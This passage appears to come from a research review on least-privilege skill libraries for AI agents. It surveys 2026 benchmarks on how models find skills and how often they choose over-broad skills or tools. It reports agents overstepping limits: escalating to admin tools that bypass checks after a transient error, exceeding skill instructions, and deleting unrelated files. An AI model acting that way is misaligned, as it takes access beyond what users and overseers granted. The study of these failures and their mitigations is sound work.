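Some of the skipped skills may have been unnecessary, because a model can often do a task without a particular piece of advice. But when an exact fit consists of several skills, skipping any one of them leaves the task without a permission it needs.

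If an agent independently has a 95% chance of finding each of the n skills it needs, its chance of finding all of them is 0.95ⁿ. The table applies this formula to three of the exact libraries for the five mailbox tasks.

| Library | Skills needed to arrange a meeting | Chance of finding them all | Average chance over the five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skill per task | 1 | 95% | 95% |
| {M,A}, {D,S}, {C,E} | 3 | 86% | 91% |
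| One skill per permission | 6 | 74% | 83% |

All three libraries contain an exact fit for every task, but the agent would miss part of that fit about three times as often with single-permission skills as with task-specific ones. This difference is a reason to let some skills overlap, as in the mailbox library with {M,A,D,S}.

Chen and colleagues found that the chances multiply in roughly this way when a model has to choose all the skills before it starts. Carrying out one step correctly before choosing the next skill improved difficult later choices by a factor of about four. An agent that reads the message first, for example, may more easily see that it needs the calendar. Loading skills one at a time therefore seems better than planning the whole combination in advance, and it also keeps the agent from holding permissions before it needs them.

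### Menus

A host can shorten the list by asking the model to choose a category first and then a skill within it. Li tested these two-stage menus on libraries of up to 120 skills, in groups of three similar ones. With 60 or more skills, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from about 45% with a single list to 83–85% with a menu, and GPT-4o's rose from about 63% to 72%.

These numbers are hard to interpret because the three skills in each group were near-synonyms, such as "Calculate Sum", "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers", and Li counted only one of them as correct. Many of the choices marked wrong would presumably have produced the right answer. Oddly, the weaker model did better with the menu. The experiment supports using menus to reach the right group, but it is weaker evidence on whether a model can choose correctly within that group.

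For the mailbox assistant, the first menu could offer "mail" and "calendar", and the calendar menu could offer "read" and "edit". This puts the two similar skills next to each other in a short list, where the difference in permissions is easy to see. But a wrong choice in the first menu hides the right skill, and the assistant has to go through the menus twice for a task that needs both mail and calendar.

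### Search and preselection

The host can also select a few skills before the agent starts and hide the rest. Liu, Chen and Zhang compared three ways to do this, each selecting at most five skills. In the first, a model chose from the full list. The second used embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings, and picked the five closest matches. The third, a hybrid, had a model write several search queries, gathered candidates with embeddings, and had the model choose among them.

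With 100 added skills, asking a model to select skills worked best, raising the share of needed skills that the agent loaded from 53.3% to 73.0%. With 1,000, the hybrid method raised that share from 27.4% to 67.1% and the share of tasks solved from 38.6% to 52.8%. With 10,000, a list too long for a model to read directly, the agent solved 50.4% of tasks with the hybrid method, compared with 41.5% with embeddings alone. The hybrid method also reduced token use. With 1,000 added skills, the average run used about 550,000 tokens, compared with nearly two million with the full list, although the selection took around 40 seconds.

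The limit of five skills could be a problem for a finely divided library. With one skill per permission, arranging a meeting by email takes six skills, so the preselector would have to leave out at least one. The library would then contain an exact fit for the task, but the agent would not see all of it. Similar skills make this worse, because "read calendar" and "edit calendar" will both match most requests about calendars and may take two of the five places. A host could raise the limit or let the agent search again during the task.

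Search misses more of the relevant skills as collections grow. Liu, Ji and colleagues searched their 34,198 skills for those that SkillsBench supplies with each task. The five closest matches to the task description included 47.0% of them on average. Letting an agent write its own queries and inspect the results raised this to 65.5%, but an agent that could search only by keyword found 26.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 40.1% of the time when it had to find its own skills, compared with 35.4% with no skills.

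*SkillsVote* (2026) extended the test to 79,141 skills. With every method tested, the top ten results became less likely to contain all the needed skills as the collection grew. Complete coverage is the right measure for least privilege because a set missing any needed skill is not sufficient for the task.

Searching the full text of skills as well as their descriptions might help. *Dynamic Agent Skills* reports that one study of about 80,000 skills found full-text search necessary, but Liu, Ji and colleagues found that it only raised the share of skills found in the top five results from 63.5% to 65.5%. A search engine for a least-privilege library could also index each skill's permissions, which neither descriptions nor instructions reliably state.

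Facts already available to the host, such as the account and environment in the maintenance example, are a better filter than similarity because no model has to judge them. *SkillOps* (2026) offers some related evidence. When every method received the correct task details in structured form, several improved as the library grew.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies measured different things, so their numbers are not estimates of a single effect. The table compares four of them.

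| Study | Largest library | Skills added | Could the agent load nothing? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 200 | Artificial, many of them similar | No | Wrong skill |
| Song and Wei | 202 | Skills for other benchmark tasks | Yes | No skill for Haiku, wrong skill for Sonnet |
| Han and colleagues | 30 | Random | Yes | No skill |
| Liu, Chen and Zhang | about 1,000 without preselection | Random | Yes | No skill |

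When a test requires an answer, an agent that is unsure makes wrong choices, whereas an agent with a task to finish can ignore the skill list. This probably explains most of the difference between Li's results and the others. The kind of skill added also matters. Adding ten random skills barely affected the agents in Liu, Chen and Zhang's study, while adding a handful of similar ones lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by almost eight points in Liu, Ji and colleagues' study. A least-privilege split is more like adding similar skills, so tests with random additions probably underestimate how much each extra skill reduces performance.

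Agents can also succeed at tasks without finding the relevant skills. On a subset of 37 tasks, Liu, Chen and Zhang found that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 64.9% with no added skills and 62.2% with 1,000 added, but the share of needed skills it loaded fell from 81.3% to 30.9%. Strong models can often do a task without the skill, and the scoring was lenient because a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Song and Wei probably found larger drops partly because they kept only tasks in which the skills helped.

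The software around the model also matters. In Han and colleagues' main test, GLM-5.1 loaded the relevant skill in 32% of runs in Claude Code and 71% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. GPT-5.5 loaded it about 97% of the time in both. A designer should therefore test a proposed split with the actual model and host, especially because none of these studies included the leading models of late 2026. Better models may well find skills more reliably, but Claude Opus 4.6's results show that a strong model can still miss most of them.

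None of the reported drops measures excess permissions. Suppose an agent has to look up 100 calendar entries and loads "read calendar" for 90 of them. If it loads "edit calendar", which can also read, for the other ten, all 100 tasks succeed but ten carry an unneeded permission. If it loads nothing for those ten and the host enforces permissions, the ten tasks fail and no task has an unneeded permission. The agent chose the right skill 90% of the time in both cases, but the pass rate is higher in the case with unneeded permissions.

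## Choosing the narrower of two skills that both work

An agent that has found both a narrow skill and a broad one for its task still has to pick the narrow one (premise 4). Two 2026 benchmarks measure how often models pick the broad one instead, which is called over-privileged selection. Their results seem to contradict each other, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 40.3% of skill choices in one and on about 2.6% of cases in the other. The gap has more to do with the tests than with the model.

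### Skill choice in FORTIS

In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built three libraries of 20 skills, for email, e-commerce and files. Each skill has a privilege level from 0 to 4: observing, reading, modifying, carrying out a single action such as sending, and bulk or administrative control. Higher-level skills can often do the work of lower ones. For example, "email-observe" (level 0) counts messages and lists folders, while "email-manage" (level 4) can also read, change and send mail in bulk. Either can tell a user how many unread messages they have.

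In the first task, a model reads a request and a short description of each skill, then replies with a single skill name. The correct answer is the lowest-level skill that can do the job. The researchers left the levels and any mention of least privilege out of the prompt to see what models do without being told. Ten models each answered 600 requests.

The models chose a skill above the correct level or gave no usable answer on 35.5% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 52.7% (GPT-5.4) of requests. This failure rate depended heavily on how the request was worded.

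| Model | Clear request | Wording implies a wide scope | Verb has several meanings | Wording suggests full control | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.3% | 77.3% | 33.3% | 19.2% | 35.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3% | 81.3% | 42.8% | 21.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 82.7% | 41.4% | 20.0% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5.0% | 75.3% | 51.4% | 33.3% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 84.0% | 53.3% | 40.8% | 51.2% |
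| GPT-5.4 | 10.8% | 87.3% | 61.9% | 35.0% | 52.7% |

Across all ten models, rates ranged from 3.3% to 16.7% for clear requests and from 75.3% to 87.3% for requests with ambiguous scope. The overall rates therefore depend on how many requests of each kind the benchmark contains. The published percentages fit a mix of 120 clear requests and 480 ambiguous ones. If four in five requests were clear instead, Claude Opus 4.7 would fail on about 11% of all requests rather than 35.5%. Li and colleagues argue that ambiguity is normal in real requests, which is plausible, but they did not measure how common it is.

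GPT-5.5 chose too high a level for 30.5% of the requests, the lowest share of the ten models, but it also gave no usable answer to about 21%. Among the requests it did answer, it chose too high a level for 38%, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.7. Some of the missing answers may have been cut short, since the test limited replies to between 128 and 512 tokens.

According to the paper's summary, failures always go "toward more privilege, never toward less", but this is because the definition of failure excludes choices with too little privilege. In the first task, exact matches and failures account for 89–95% of requests, so models gave some other wrong answer to the remaining 5–11%. Most of these answers were presumably skills too weak for the job, although some may have been the wrong skill at the right level, which FORTIS doesn't label separately. In the second task, the remainder is 17–29%.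 Models choose too much privilege more often than too little, but choosing too little is also common and would leave the agent without a sufficient skill.

### The right answer to a vague request

Suppose a user tells the mailbox assistant, "Sort out my Friday." If the user wants to see the day's events, the skill {C} is the correct choice, but if they want meetings moved, {C} is not sufficient. FORTIS fixes the lowest sufficient skill for each request in advance, and deliberately words many of the requests to hint at a broader one. The model receives only the wording, so it fails if it follows the hint.

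Two of the paper's authors checked the answers to 200 requests, half of them from the first task, and initially agreed on 96.5%. This shows that the answers follow the design consistently, but not that an ordinary reader of the request, or the user who wrote it, would pick the same skill.

There is still a good argument for the narrow choice. An agent that starts with {C} can load another skill if it needs to move a meeting, whereas an agent that starts with too much access may do damage before anyone notices. But nobody told the models to follow this policy, and they could not ask the user what "sort out" meant because the prompt allowed only a skill name. The high failure rates therefore show that models often choose broad skills when nobody has stated the scope, which is a real problem for a deployed agent. They are weaker evidence that models choose broad skills when a request clearly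 needs only a narrow one.

FORTIS does not cleanly separate finding a skill (premise 3) from preferring it (premise 4) either. A model reading 20 descriptions might overlook the narrow skill or misunderstand it. But failure rates were low on clear requests, which used the same library, and this suggests that finding the skill was not the main difficulty.

Stating the scope also makes a large difference when agents carry out tasks. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks and recorded actions that went beyond the request, such as deleting unrelated files. Claude Code never exceeded its authorisation when the prompt included a statement of what it was authorised to do, but it did so in 17.1% of the same scenarios when the researchers removed only that statement. Across the models they compared, removing the statement raised the rate by 12 to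 17 percentage points.

### Tool choice under an assigned skill

The second FORTIS task starts after the skill choice. The model receives the correct skill, its full document, and all the tools for the domain (62 for email and 56 for each other domain). It must return a list of tool calls that fulfils the request within the skill's limits. Nothing enforces these limits, so the model can list tools that the skill's document rules out.

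The ten models failed on between 45.2% (Qwen 3.6-Max) and 66.6% (GPT-5.4) of 1,543 requests. The table shows the range for each type of request.

| Type of request | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Clear | 4.5–50.9% |
| A broader tool needs fewer arguments | 75.0–97.8% |
| The request names several targets | 12.2–68.0% |
| The request is close to the skill's limits | 71.1–96.0% |

FORTIS deliberately makes its narrow tools require more arguments, which are values the caller has to supply, such as a folder name. To count unread messages, "count_in_folder" needs a folder and an account, while "inbox_summary" needs no arguments but covers the whole mailbox. Two of Li and colleagues' examples are clear cases of over-privileged selection. In one, a model working under "email-observe" had to count unread messages, find newsletters and list folders. It used the narrow tool to list folders but chose level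 4 tools for the other two steps. In the other, GPT-5.4 had to search two folders for the word "budget" and used one tool that searches every folder and account, instead of calling the single-folder tool twice.

Other failures are more doubtful, because the scoring formula counts a response as over-privileged if it contains any tool outside the reference answer, whatever that tool's level. Suppose the request is to reply to a message, and the reference answer contains only the reply tool, with a placeholder for the message's identifier. A model that first looked up the identifier with a level 0 search would count as over-privileged, even though the search adds less power than the reply.

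The e-commerce results add to this doubt. No model matched the reference answer on more than 2.2% of e-commerce requests, and three never matched it. On email requests, the models matched it 29.6–55.0% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute the low e-commerce rates to the way the e-commerce tools overlap. But the reference answers may be too restrictive, since ten models from different companies almost never gave them.

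In at least one example, the narrow tool cannot do what the user asked. The user asks for an urgent email to be sent "with HIGH priority", but the tool within the skill's limits has no priority setting. A model chose a level 4 tool that has one, which counted as a failure. According to the paper, the model should have used the narrow tool and mentioned the limitation, but the prompt allowed only a list of tool calls with no explanation. The narrow tool was not sufficient for this request under the definition used for skill libraries, so the example tests obedience to the skill's limits rather than a choice between two tools that both work.

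The paper also concludes that larger models are not reliably safer, partly because GPT-5.4 had higher failure rates than GPT-5.4-mini in every setting. That holds for skill selection, but in the second task GPT-5.4 chose over-privileged tools less often than the smaller model (43.8% against 58.8%). Its failure rate there was higher only because it gave no usable answer to 22.8% of requests. Claude Opus 4.7 did better overall than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both tasks.

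Despite the scoring problems, the second task supports a point from earlier research that agents do not reliably follow limits written in a skill's instructions. Models were given the limits and still exceeded them, often because another tool was easier to call.

### Six tools that all work

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) removes much of this ambiguity. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios, each with a specific request and six tools. Three are "standard" tools, and three are "risk" tools that have broader access, have wider effects or bypass safeguards. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each of the six tools could complete the task alone. An agent hardly has to search when three of only six tools are acceptable, so the benchmark is closer to a test of premise 4 than FORTIS is.

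In this benchmark, unlike in FORTIS, narrow tools can fail. The first call to each standard tool returns a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance, and a second call to the same tool succeeds. Risk tools always work. The agent has five turns, and the benchmark counts a case as over-privileged if the agent calls a risk tool before it has tried all three standard ones.

In one scenario, the agent has to enrol a student in a biology course. A small model, Qwen3-4B, first called the normal enrolment tool and got an error message with a request to retry. It then called "admin_force_entry_tool", which enrolled the student without the usual checks.

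Six of the 11 models did something similar in more than 30% of scenarios. Among small models, the rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Among larger ones, it was 33.3% for Qwen3.5-397B, 21.0% for Kimi K2.5, 9.7% for GPT-5.2 and 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

GPT-5.2 chose an over-privileged risk tool in 53 scenarios, nearly always in reaction to a failure. It made that choice on its first call in only five of them, after one standard tool had failed in 13, and after two had failed in 35. It began with a narrow tool in over 99% of all scenarios.

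The models' choices depended on the kind of privilege too. Qwen3.5-397B chose tools that bypassed safety checks in 45.7% of the relevant scenarios and tools with higher authority in 42.4%, but tools that affected more people or resources than necessary in only 13.1%. Nine of the 11 models chose this last kind least often. This is mildly encouraging for a library divided by resource, where the broad skill usually differs from the narrow one in how much it can reach.

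### Why one model scores 40% and 3%

Claude Sonnet 4.6's failure rates on the two benchmarks are much closer when the requests are equally clear. It failed on 3.3% of clear FORTIS requests (about four of 120) and 2.6% of ToolPrivBench cases (14 of 544). Ambiguous requests account for nearly all of its 40.3% failure rate on FORTIS.

Names and descriptions probably contribute as well. Yang and colleagues required neutral descriptions, but many of their risk tools have names that reveal their power, such as "modify_global_cluster_configmap" or "admin_api_config_override". FORTIS describes the broad skill as convenient. For example, the sample prompt describes email-manage as organising mail in bulk "with fewer parameters". ToolPrivBench gives the broad tools no such advantage, although the errors make them more reliable.

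A third reason is that ToolPrivBench counts stopping as restraint, while FORTIS counts an empty answer as a failure. In later runs of the same ToolPrivBench scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each standard tool once, received three errors and reported the failure to the user, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools. It completed the task in only 19.9% of scenarios. The 2.6% therefore shows that the model rarely escalates, but not that it can usually complete the task with narrow tools when they malfunction.

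### Privilege labels and instructions

Those later runs tested a simple remedy, telling the agent how much privilege each tool has. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran all 544 scenarios on eight models in October 2026. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a precedent among human users, in which earlier access-control systems charged people for roles so that they would prefer cheaper ones.

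The study compared five conditions:

- The basic prompt told the agent to select the most appropriate tool and that it could retry or switch after a failure.
- Labels added a note to each tool's description with a class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10, plus one sentence in the prompt explaining the notes.
- An instruction told the agent to use the minimum necessary permissions and, after a failure, to retry or use tools of the same privilege level first.
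- A combined condition used both the labels and the instruction.
- A neutral control added notes in the same format as the labels, but they gave each tool's typical response time.

The neutral control matters because any extra text might change a model's choices. The table shows how often each model called a risk tool before trying all the standard ones, which the researchers call premature escalation.

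| Model | Basic prompt | Response times | Labels | Instruction | Labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 62.3% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 64.7% | 48.0% | 21.3% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 12.7% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 30.7% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 21.7% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 42.5% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% |
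| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 6.6% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

Labels reduced premature escalation on every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which already had almost none. Response times never significantly reduced it and increased it on two models, so the content of the labels caused the improvement. The instruction worked better than labels on the Qwen models and about as well on DeepSeek-v3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2, but using both was usually best.

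Llama-3.1-8B is a special case because labels also cut its completion rate from 82.0% to 45.2%. After an error, it often called a tool that did not exist, and it did so more often with labels. Its escalation rate is therefore lower partly because it gave up on the task in a different way.

Xu found a similar benefit with real permissions from Microsoft and Google. When six leading models saw only the names of several minimal grants, they picked the one that authorised the fewest operations in 54.6% of decisions. Showing the number of operations each grant authorised raised this to 79.9%. Three models then chose the narrowest grant almost every time, but the other three did so in only 53% to 77% of decisions.

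#### Escalation delayed and escalation avoided

An agent that escalates prematurely less often may still be using risk tools. ToolPrivBench does not count a call to a risk tool as premature if all three standard tools have already failed once, even though each would work on a second try. Parkinson and colleagues call this delayed escalation. They count escalation as avoided only if the agent completes the task without calling any risk tool.

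In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. With the basic prompt, it tried one standard tool, got an error and switched to a risk tool. With labels, it tried all three standard tools, got an error from each and switched to the same risk tool. With labels and the instruction, it called the first standard tool again, and the call succeeded. ToolPrivBench counts only the first run as over-privileged, although the agent used the same risk tool in the second.

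For most models, labels alone mainly changed the order in which the agent tried its tools. On DeepSeek-v3.2, premature escalation fell by 12.9 points, but delayed escalation rose by 21.3. Kimi K2.5 had a premature escalation rate of only 18.0% with the basic prompt, but it used a risk tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios. The next table shows how often each model completed the task without using a risk tool.

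| Model | Basic prompt | Labels | Instruction | Labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.4% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.8% | 14.0% | 24.4% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1% | 41.4% | 63.4% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
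| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

The instruction had a larger effect here, but it does more than state a preference for low privilege. It also advises the agent to retry after a failure, and retrying works in every scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever escalated early even without the instruction, yet adding it raised the model's safe completion rate from 11.9% to 30.0%, probably by encouraging it to retry. An instruction that stated only the preference might have had a smaller effect.

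Delayed escalation is also easier to defend than it looks in the table. An agent that has received errors from three different tools cannot know that a second attempt will work. The user might want it to use a stronger tool, wait or report the problem. Where a risk tool could do serious damage, stopping may be better than either kind of escalation, although ToolPrivBench treats completion with a narrow tool as the best outcome.

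#### How good the labels have to be

A language model drafted the labels for all 3,264 tools without seeing which were standard and which were risk tools. An independent person then labelled a sample of 150 and agreed with the model's class for 82%. The risk tools had higher costs than the standard ones in every scenario, so the labels were a more reliable guide to the right choice than they might be in a real library.

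Parkinson and colleagues also tested other forms of label on 100 scenarios with two small Qwen models. Sorting the costs into low, medium and high worked about as well as the full label or better. A label with only the class helped the smaller model but not the larger one. Replacing 30% of the costs with random numbers left most of the benefit. With so few scenarios, these differences are uncertain by about nine points either way.

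The test with random costs shows that labels do not need to be perfect, but also that a model may follow a wrong one. The developer of a marketplace skill could label it "read, cost 1/10" when it can delete files. The host or a reviewer should therefore write the labels, or at least compute them from permissions that the runtime can verify.

### Training models to choose less privilege

Training against harmful behaviour does not necessarily teach a model to prefer narrow tools. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after AgentAlign, which trains agents to refuse harmful requests. It reduced the harmfulness score of Ministral-8B from 67.4% to 10.5%, but the model's rate of over-privileged selection fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Qwen2.5-7B also became much less harmful, yet its rate of over-privileged selection rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense, because learning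 to refuse harmful requests teaches a model little about which tool to use for a harmless task such as enrolling a student.

They then trained small Qwen3 models to make this choice. The models first learned from 1,994 worked examples of comparing permissions and retrying after temporary errors, then practiced on further tasks through reinforcement learning. Completing a task with standard tools earned 1 point, using a risk tool after trying every standard one earned 0.3, and using a risk tool earlier lost 1 point, with small adjustments for length and efficiency. Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged selection fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics changed little.

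The training and test scenarios did not overlap, but in both, standard tools failed once and then worked, while risk tools always worked. A model could therefore do well by learning to retry a tool that fails. This would be useful in practice, but it is narrower than a general habit of comparing permissions.

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) provides a better test of whether restraint carries over to new settings. Tu and Tu trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,500 tasks in a command line and in simulated services. Each action received six scores between 0 and 1, for changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting a wide area and leaving lasting changes. If the agent's highest value for any of these scores during a task exceeded the value that the task allowed, the excess reduced the reward.

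On 500 of the researchers' own held-out tasks, the model completed the task correctly and without a recorded excess in 98.5% of runs, up from 64.4%. This model came from the best of three training runs, and the other two reached only about 86% on a shorter version of the test. The best model improved little on the two outside benchmarks. Over-privileged selection went from 45.2% to 45.0% on ToolPrivBench with the basic prompt, and fell by less than two points, to 49.5%, on skill selection in FORTIS.

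Tu and Tu then added 400 training tasks. Half came from the original set, and the other half followed the style of ToolPrivBench, with temporary failures and tempting shortcuts. The table shows how each stage affected results on ToolPrivBench.

| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | Basic prompt | With a least-privilege instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.2% | 41.2% |
| After 1,500 tasks | 45.0% | 37.9% |
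| After 400 further tasks | 38.1% | 26.7% |

The model improved once its training included the kind of situation it would face, and the instruction became more effective at each stage. FORTIS skill selection again barely changed, and over-privilege was 48.8%. Restraint seems to depend on the setting, at least for a model of this size. A company that trains its model to retry failed tools can't assume that the model will also pick narrow skills when requests are vague.

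### Which models the results describe

The training experiments used small models of at most eight billion parameters. FORTIS includes GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The largest commercial models in both ToolPrivBench studies, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are a little older. None of these is among the leading models of late 2026. In Xu's October 2026 test, unnamed frontier models almost always chose a minimal grant when told to, so strong models may already find such an instruction easy to follow when there are few options and their names are informative.

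Extending that result to other settings would be risky. A newer model might have the same split between clear and unclear requests as Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only a test with both kinds of request would show it.

### Writing narrow skills that models will choose

A skill library's author controls how visible the difference in privilege is, how many arguments the narrow skill requires, and how reliably it works, but not how users phrase their requests or how a company trains its model.

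The broad skill's description should state what it adds as plainly as the narrow skill's description states what it leaves out. For the mailbox assistant, "Can change and delete events; use only when the user asks for a change" is better than "Complete calendar management in one step". The host can also add a label that presents this difference as a drawback. If the library's owner also controls the system prompt, adding a least-privilege instruction is likely to help more than labels alone, especially if the instruction covers what to do after an error.

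The arguments a skill requires can affect which skill an agent picks, which is easy to overlook because they seem unrelated to security. If "read calendar" requires an account, a calendar name and exact dates, while "manage calendar" accepts a plain sentence, the broad skill is easier to use. FORTIS's strict scoring probably inflates the 75–98% failure rates in its convenience setting, but the same scoring gave much lower rates for clear requests. The skill's author can give the narrow skill sensible defaults, such as the user's own calendar and the current week, or have the host supply the values. The defaults have to be narrow too. A "read calendar" skill that searches every colleague's calendar when the user names none would require one less argument but grant more access.

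The reliability of the standard tools may matter most. In Parkinson and colleagues' control runs without failures, Qwen3-30B-A3B used a risk tool in 6.1% of scenarios. When every standard tool failed on its first call, it escalated prematurely in 63.4%. If failures affected 20% of tasks and the model behaved the same way, it would escalate in about 18% of all tasks. Reducing failures to 5% of tasks would lower this to 9% without changing the model or the permissions. The size of the effect on larger models is unknown because the researchers ran this control on only three small models, one of which, Llama-3.1-8B, was not affected by failures.

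A skill's script can retry after a temporary error before it reports anything to the model. This is probably safer than an error message that suggests a retry, since Qwen3-4B escalated immediately after receiving such a message in the enrolment example. Automatic retries suit skills that only read. For a skill that sends messages, the script must first check whether the earlier attempt went through, or the recipient may get the same message twice.

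## Splitting, merging and nesting overlapping skills

A skill's author can make a narrow skill easier to choose, but the library's owner decides whether that skill exists. When skills overlap, the owner can rearrange them in three ways. Splitting replaces a skill with narrower ones that together grant the same permissions. Merging replaces several skills with one that grants all their permissions. Nesting keeps a narrow skill alongside a broader one that grants the same permissions and more.

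### Three ways to arrange a calendar

The mailbox assistant uses the calendar to answer questions such as "When am I free?", which needs only C, and to move meetings, which needs C and E. Each arrangement handles these tasks differently.

| Arrangement | Answering a question | Moving a meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint: {C} and {E} | {C} is an exact fit | The agent must load both skills |
| Nested: {C} and {C,E} | {C} is an exact fit, but {C,E} also works | {C,E} is an exact fit |
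| Merged: {C,E} | {C,E} works, with one excess permission | {C,E} is an exact fit |

The next table shows how each arrangement affects the five premises of the least-privilege argument.

| Premise | Disjoint | Nested | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone knows what the task needs | The agent can add {E} if an edit proves necessary | The agent can move up to {C,E} | A wrong guess does no harm to the task, since the skill covers both cases |
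| 2. A narrow enough choice exists | Yes | Yes | Not for questions |
| 3. The agent finds it | Hardest, because an edit takes two similar skills | One skill is enough, but the two look alike | Easiest |
| 4. The agent prefers it | Easy, because no single broader skill can answer the question | Hardest, because {C,E} answers it too | The agent has nothing to choose between |
| 5. The runtime enforces it | The host can withdraw E after the edit and leave C | The host must replace {C,E} with {C} to do the same | The host can enforce only the broad limit |

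Suppose the assistant handles 80 questions and 20 edits. With the merged skill, all 80 questions are handled with an unneeded permission to change events. With the nested pair, this happens only when the model picks {C,E} for a question. On FORTIS, Claude Opus 4.7 failed on 3.3% of clear requests and 77.3% of requests that implied a wide scope. At those rates, about three of the 80 questions would get the unneeded permission if all were clear, and about 62 would if all implied a wide scope.

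The disjoint pair avoids the excess unless the model loads {E} unnecessarily, but the model must find both skills for every edit. If it has a 95% chance of finding each one, it will miss at least one of them in about two of the 20 edits. With a single editing skill, it would miss that skill in about one edit.

Nesting can't produce more excess privilege than merging in this example, because at worst the model picks the broad skill every time. However, nesting adds a description to the catalogue and makes the model's choice harder.

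### The case for fewer, broader skills

Companies that build agents have encouraged developers to consolidate tools. Anthropic's *Writing Effective Tools for Agents* (2025) recommended building a few tools that each handle a whole task, rather than one tool for every operation a service offers. One of its examples replaced separate tools for listing users, listing events and creating events with one tool that finds a free time and books it. OpenAI's 2025 guide to function calling suggested combining functions that a model always calls in sequence, and offering fewer than about 20 functions at a time.

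This advice conflicts with least privilege when some tasks need only one of the combined functions. Answering a question about free time, for example, requires reading the calendar but not booking meetings. If every task that uses either function needs both, combining them grants no unneeded permission. A combined tool can even give the agent less access than separate tools would. A booking tool that checks the calendar internally and returns only a confirmation doesn't show the agent what the user's other meetings are about.

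A stronger reason to merge is that separately written skills can interfere with each other. *SkillFusion* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 164 programming tasks. Agents solved 82.3% of them with a single skill. The success rate fell to 71.6% when the loaded instructions demanded incompatible actions, to 75.8% when they repeated one another, and to 77.6% when they set competing priorities, such as concise code and extensive comments. With all three problems at once, it fell to 63.1%.

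The disjoint calendar could easily have this problem. If {C} says "Never change an event" and {E} explains how to change one, an agent that loads both has contradictory instructions. To avoid this, {C} can describe the skill's limits, as in "This skill cannot change events", instead of giving the agent a general prohibition.

Too many narrow skills can also be a sign that an agent has failed to generalise. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 tasks in each of five fields, including law and finance, and let them write or revise skills after each task. GPT-4o built a larger library than GPT-5.3-Codex but used its skills less often. Guan and colleagues call this fragmentation and conclude that it burdens the agent with a growing list of skills that rarely help.

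However, the experiment did not test whether merging GPT-4o's skills would improve its results. Working through the tasks in sequence raised its average score by 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.098 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 0.058 for Claude Opus 4.7. The two newer models scored about the same with skills (0.582) as when they wrote no skills but kept their earlier work and feedback in context (0.585). Fragmentation may be wasteful, but this experiment doesn't show that it made GPT-4o worse at the tasks.

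*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the best-known benchmark for skills, provides mixed evidence on how large skills should be. It tested 18 combinations of a model and agent software on 87 tasks, with and without skills written by people. The gain in pass rate depended on how many skills came with a task and how long their instructions were.

| Tasks grouped by | Group | Number of tasks | Gain in percentage points |
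|---|---|---|---|
| Number of skills | One | 23 | 18.0 |
| | Two or three | 43 | 19.0 |
| | Four or more | 21 | 10.1 |
| Length of instructions | Compact | 22 | 19.0 |
| | Standard | 22 | 21.5 |
| | Detailed | 38 | 14.5 |
| | Comprehensive | 5 | 0.7 |

The first three rows favour libraries in which a task needs at most three skills, and the other rows favour short skills. Merging skills into one very long document could therefore lose as much from the added length as it gains from having fewer skills.

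Neither comparison is controlled, because each group contains different tasks. The groups in the first comparison at least had similar pass rates without skills, between 32% and 35%. In the second, the "standard" tasks had a pass rate of 19.8% without skills, about half the rate of the others, and only five tasks had comprehensive instructions.

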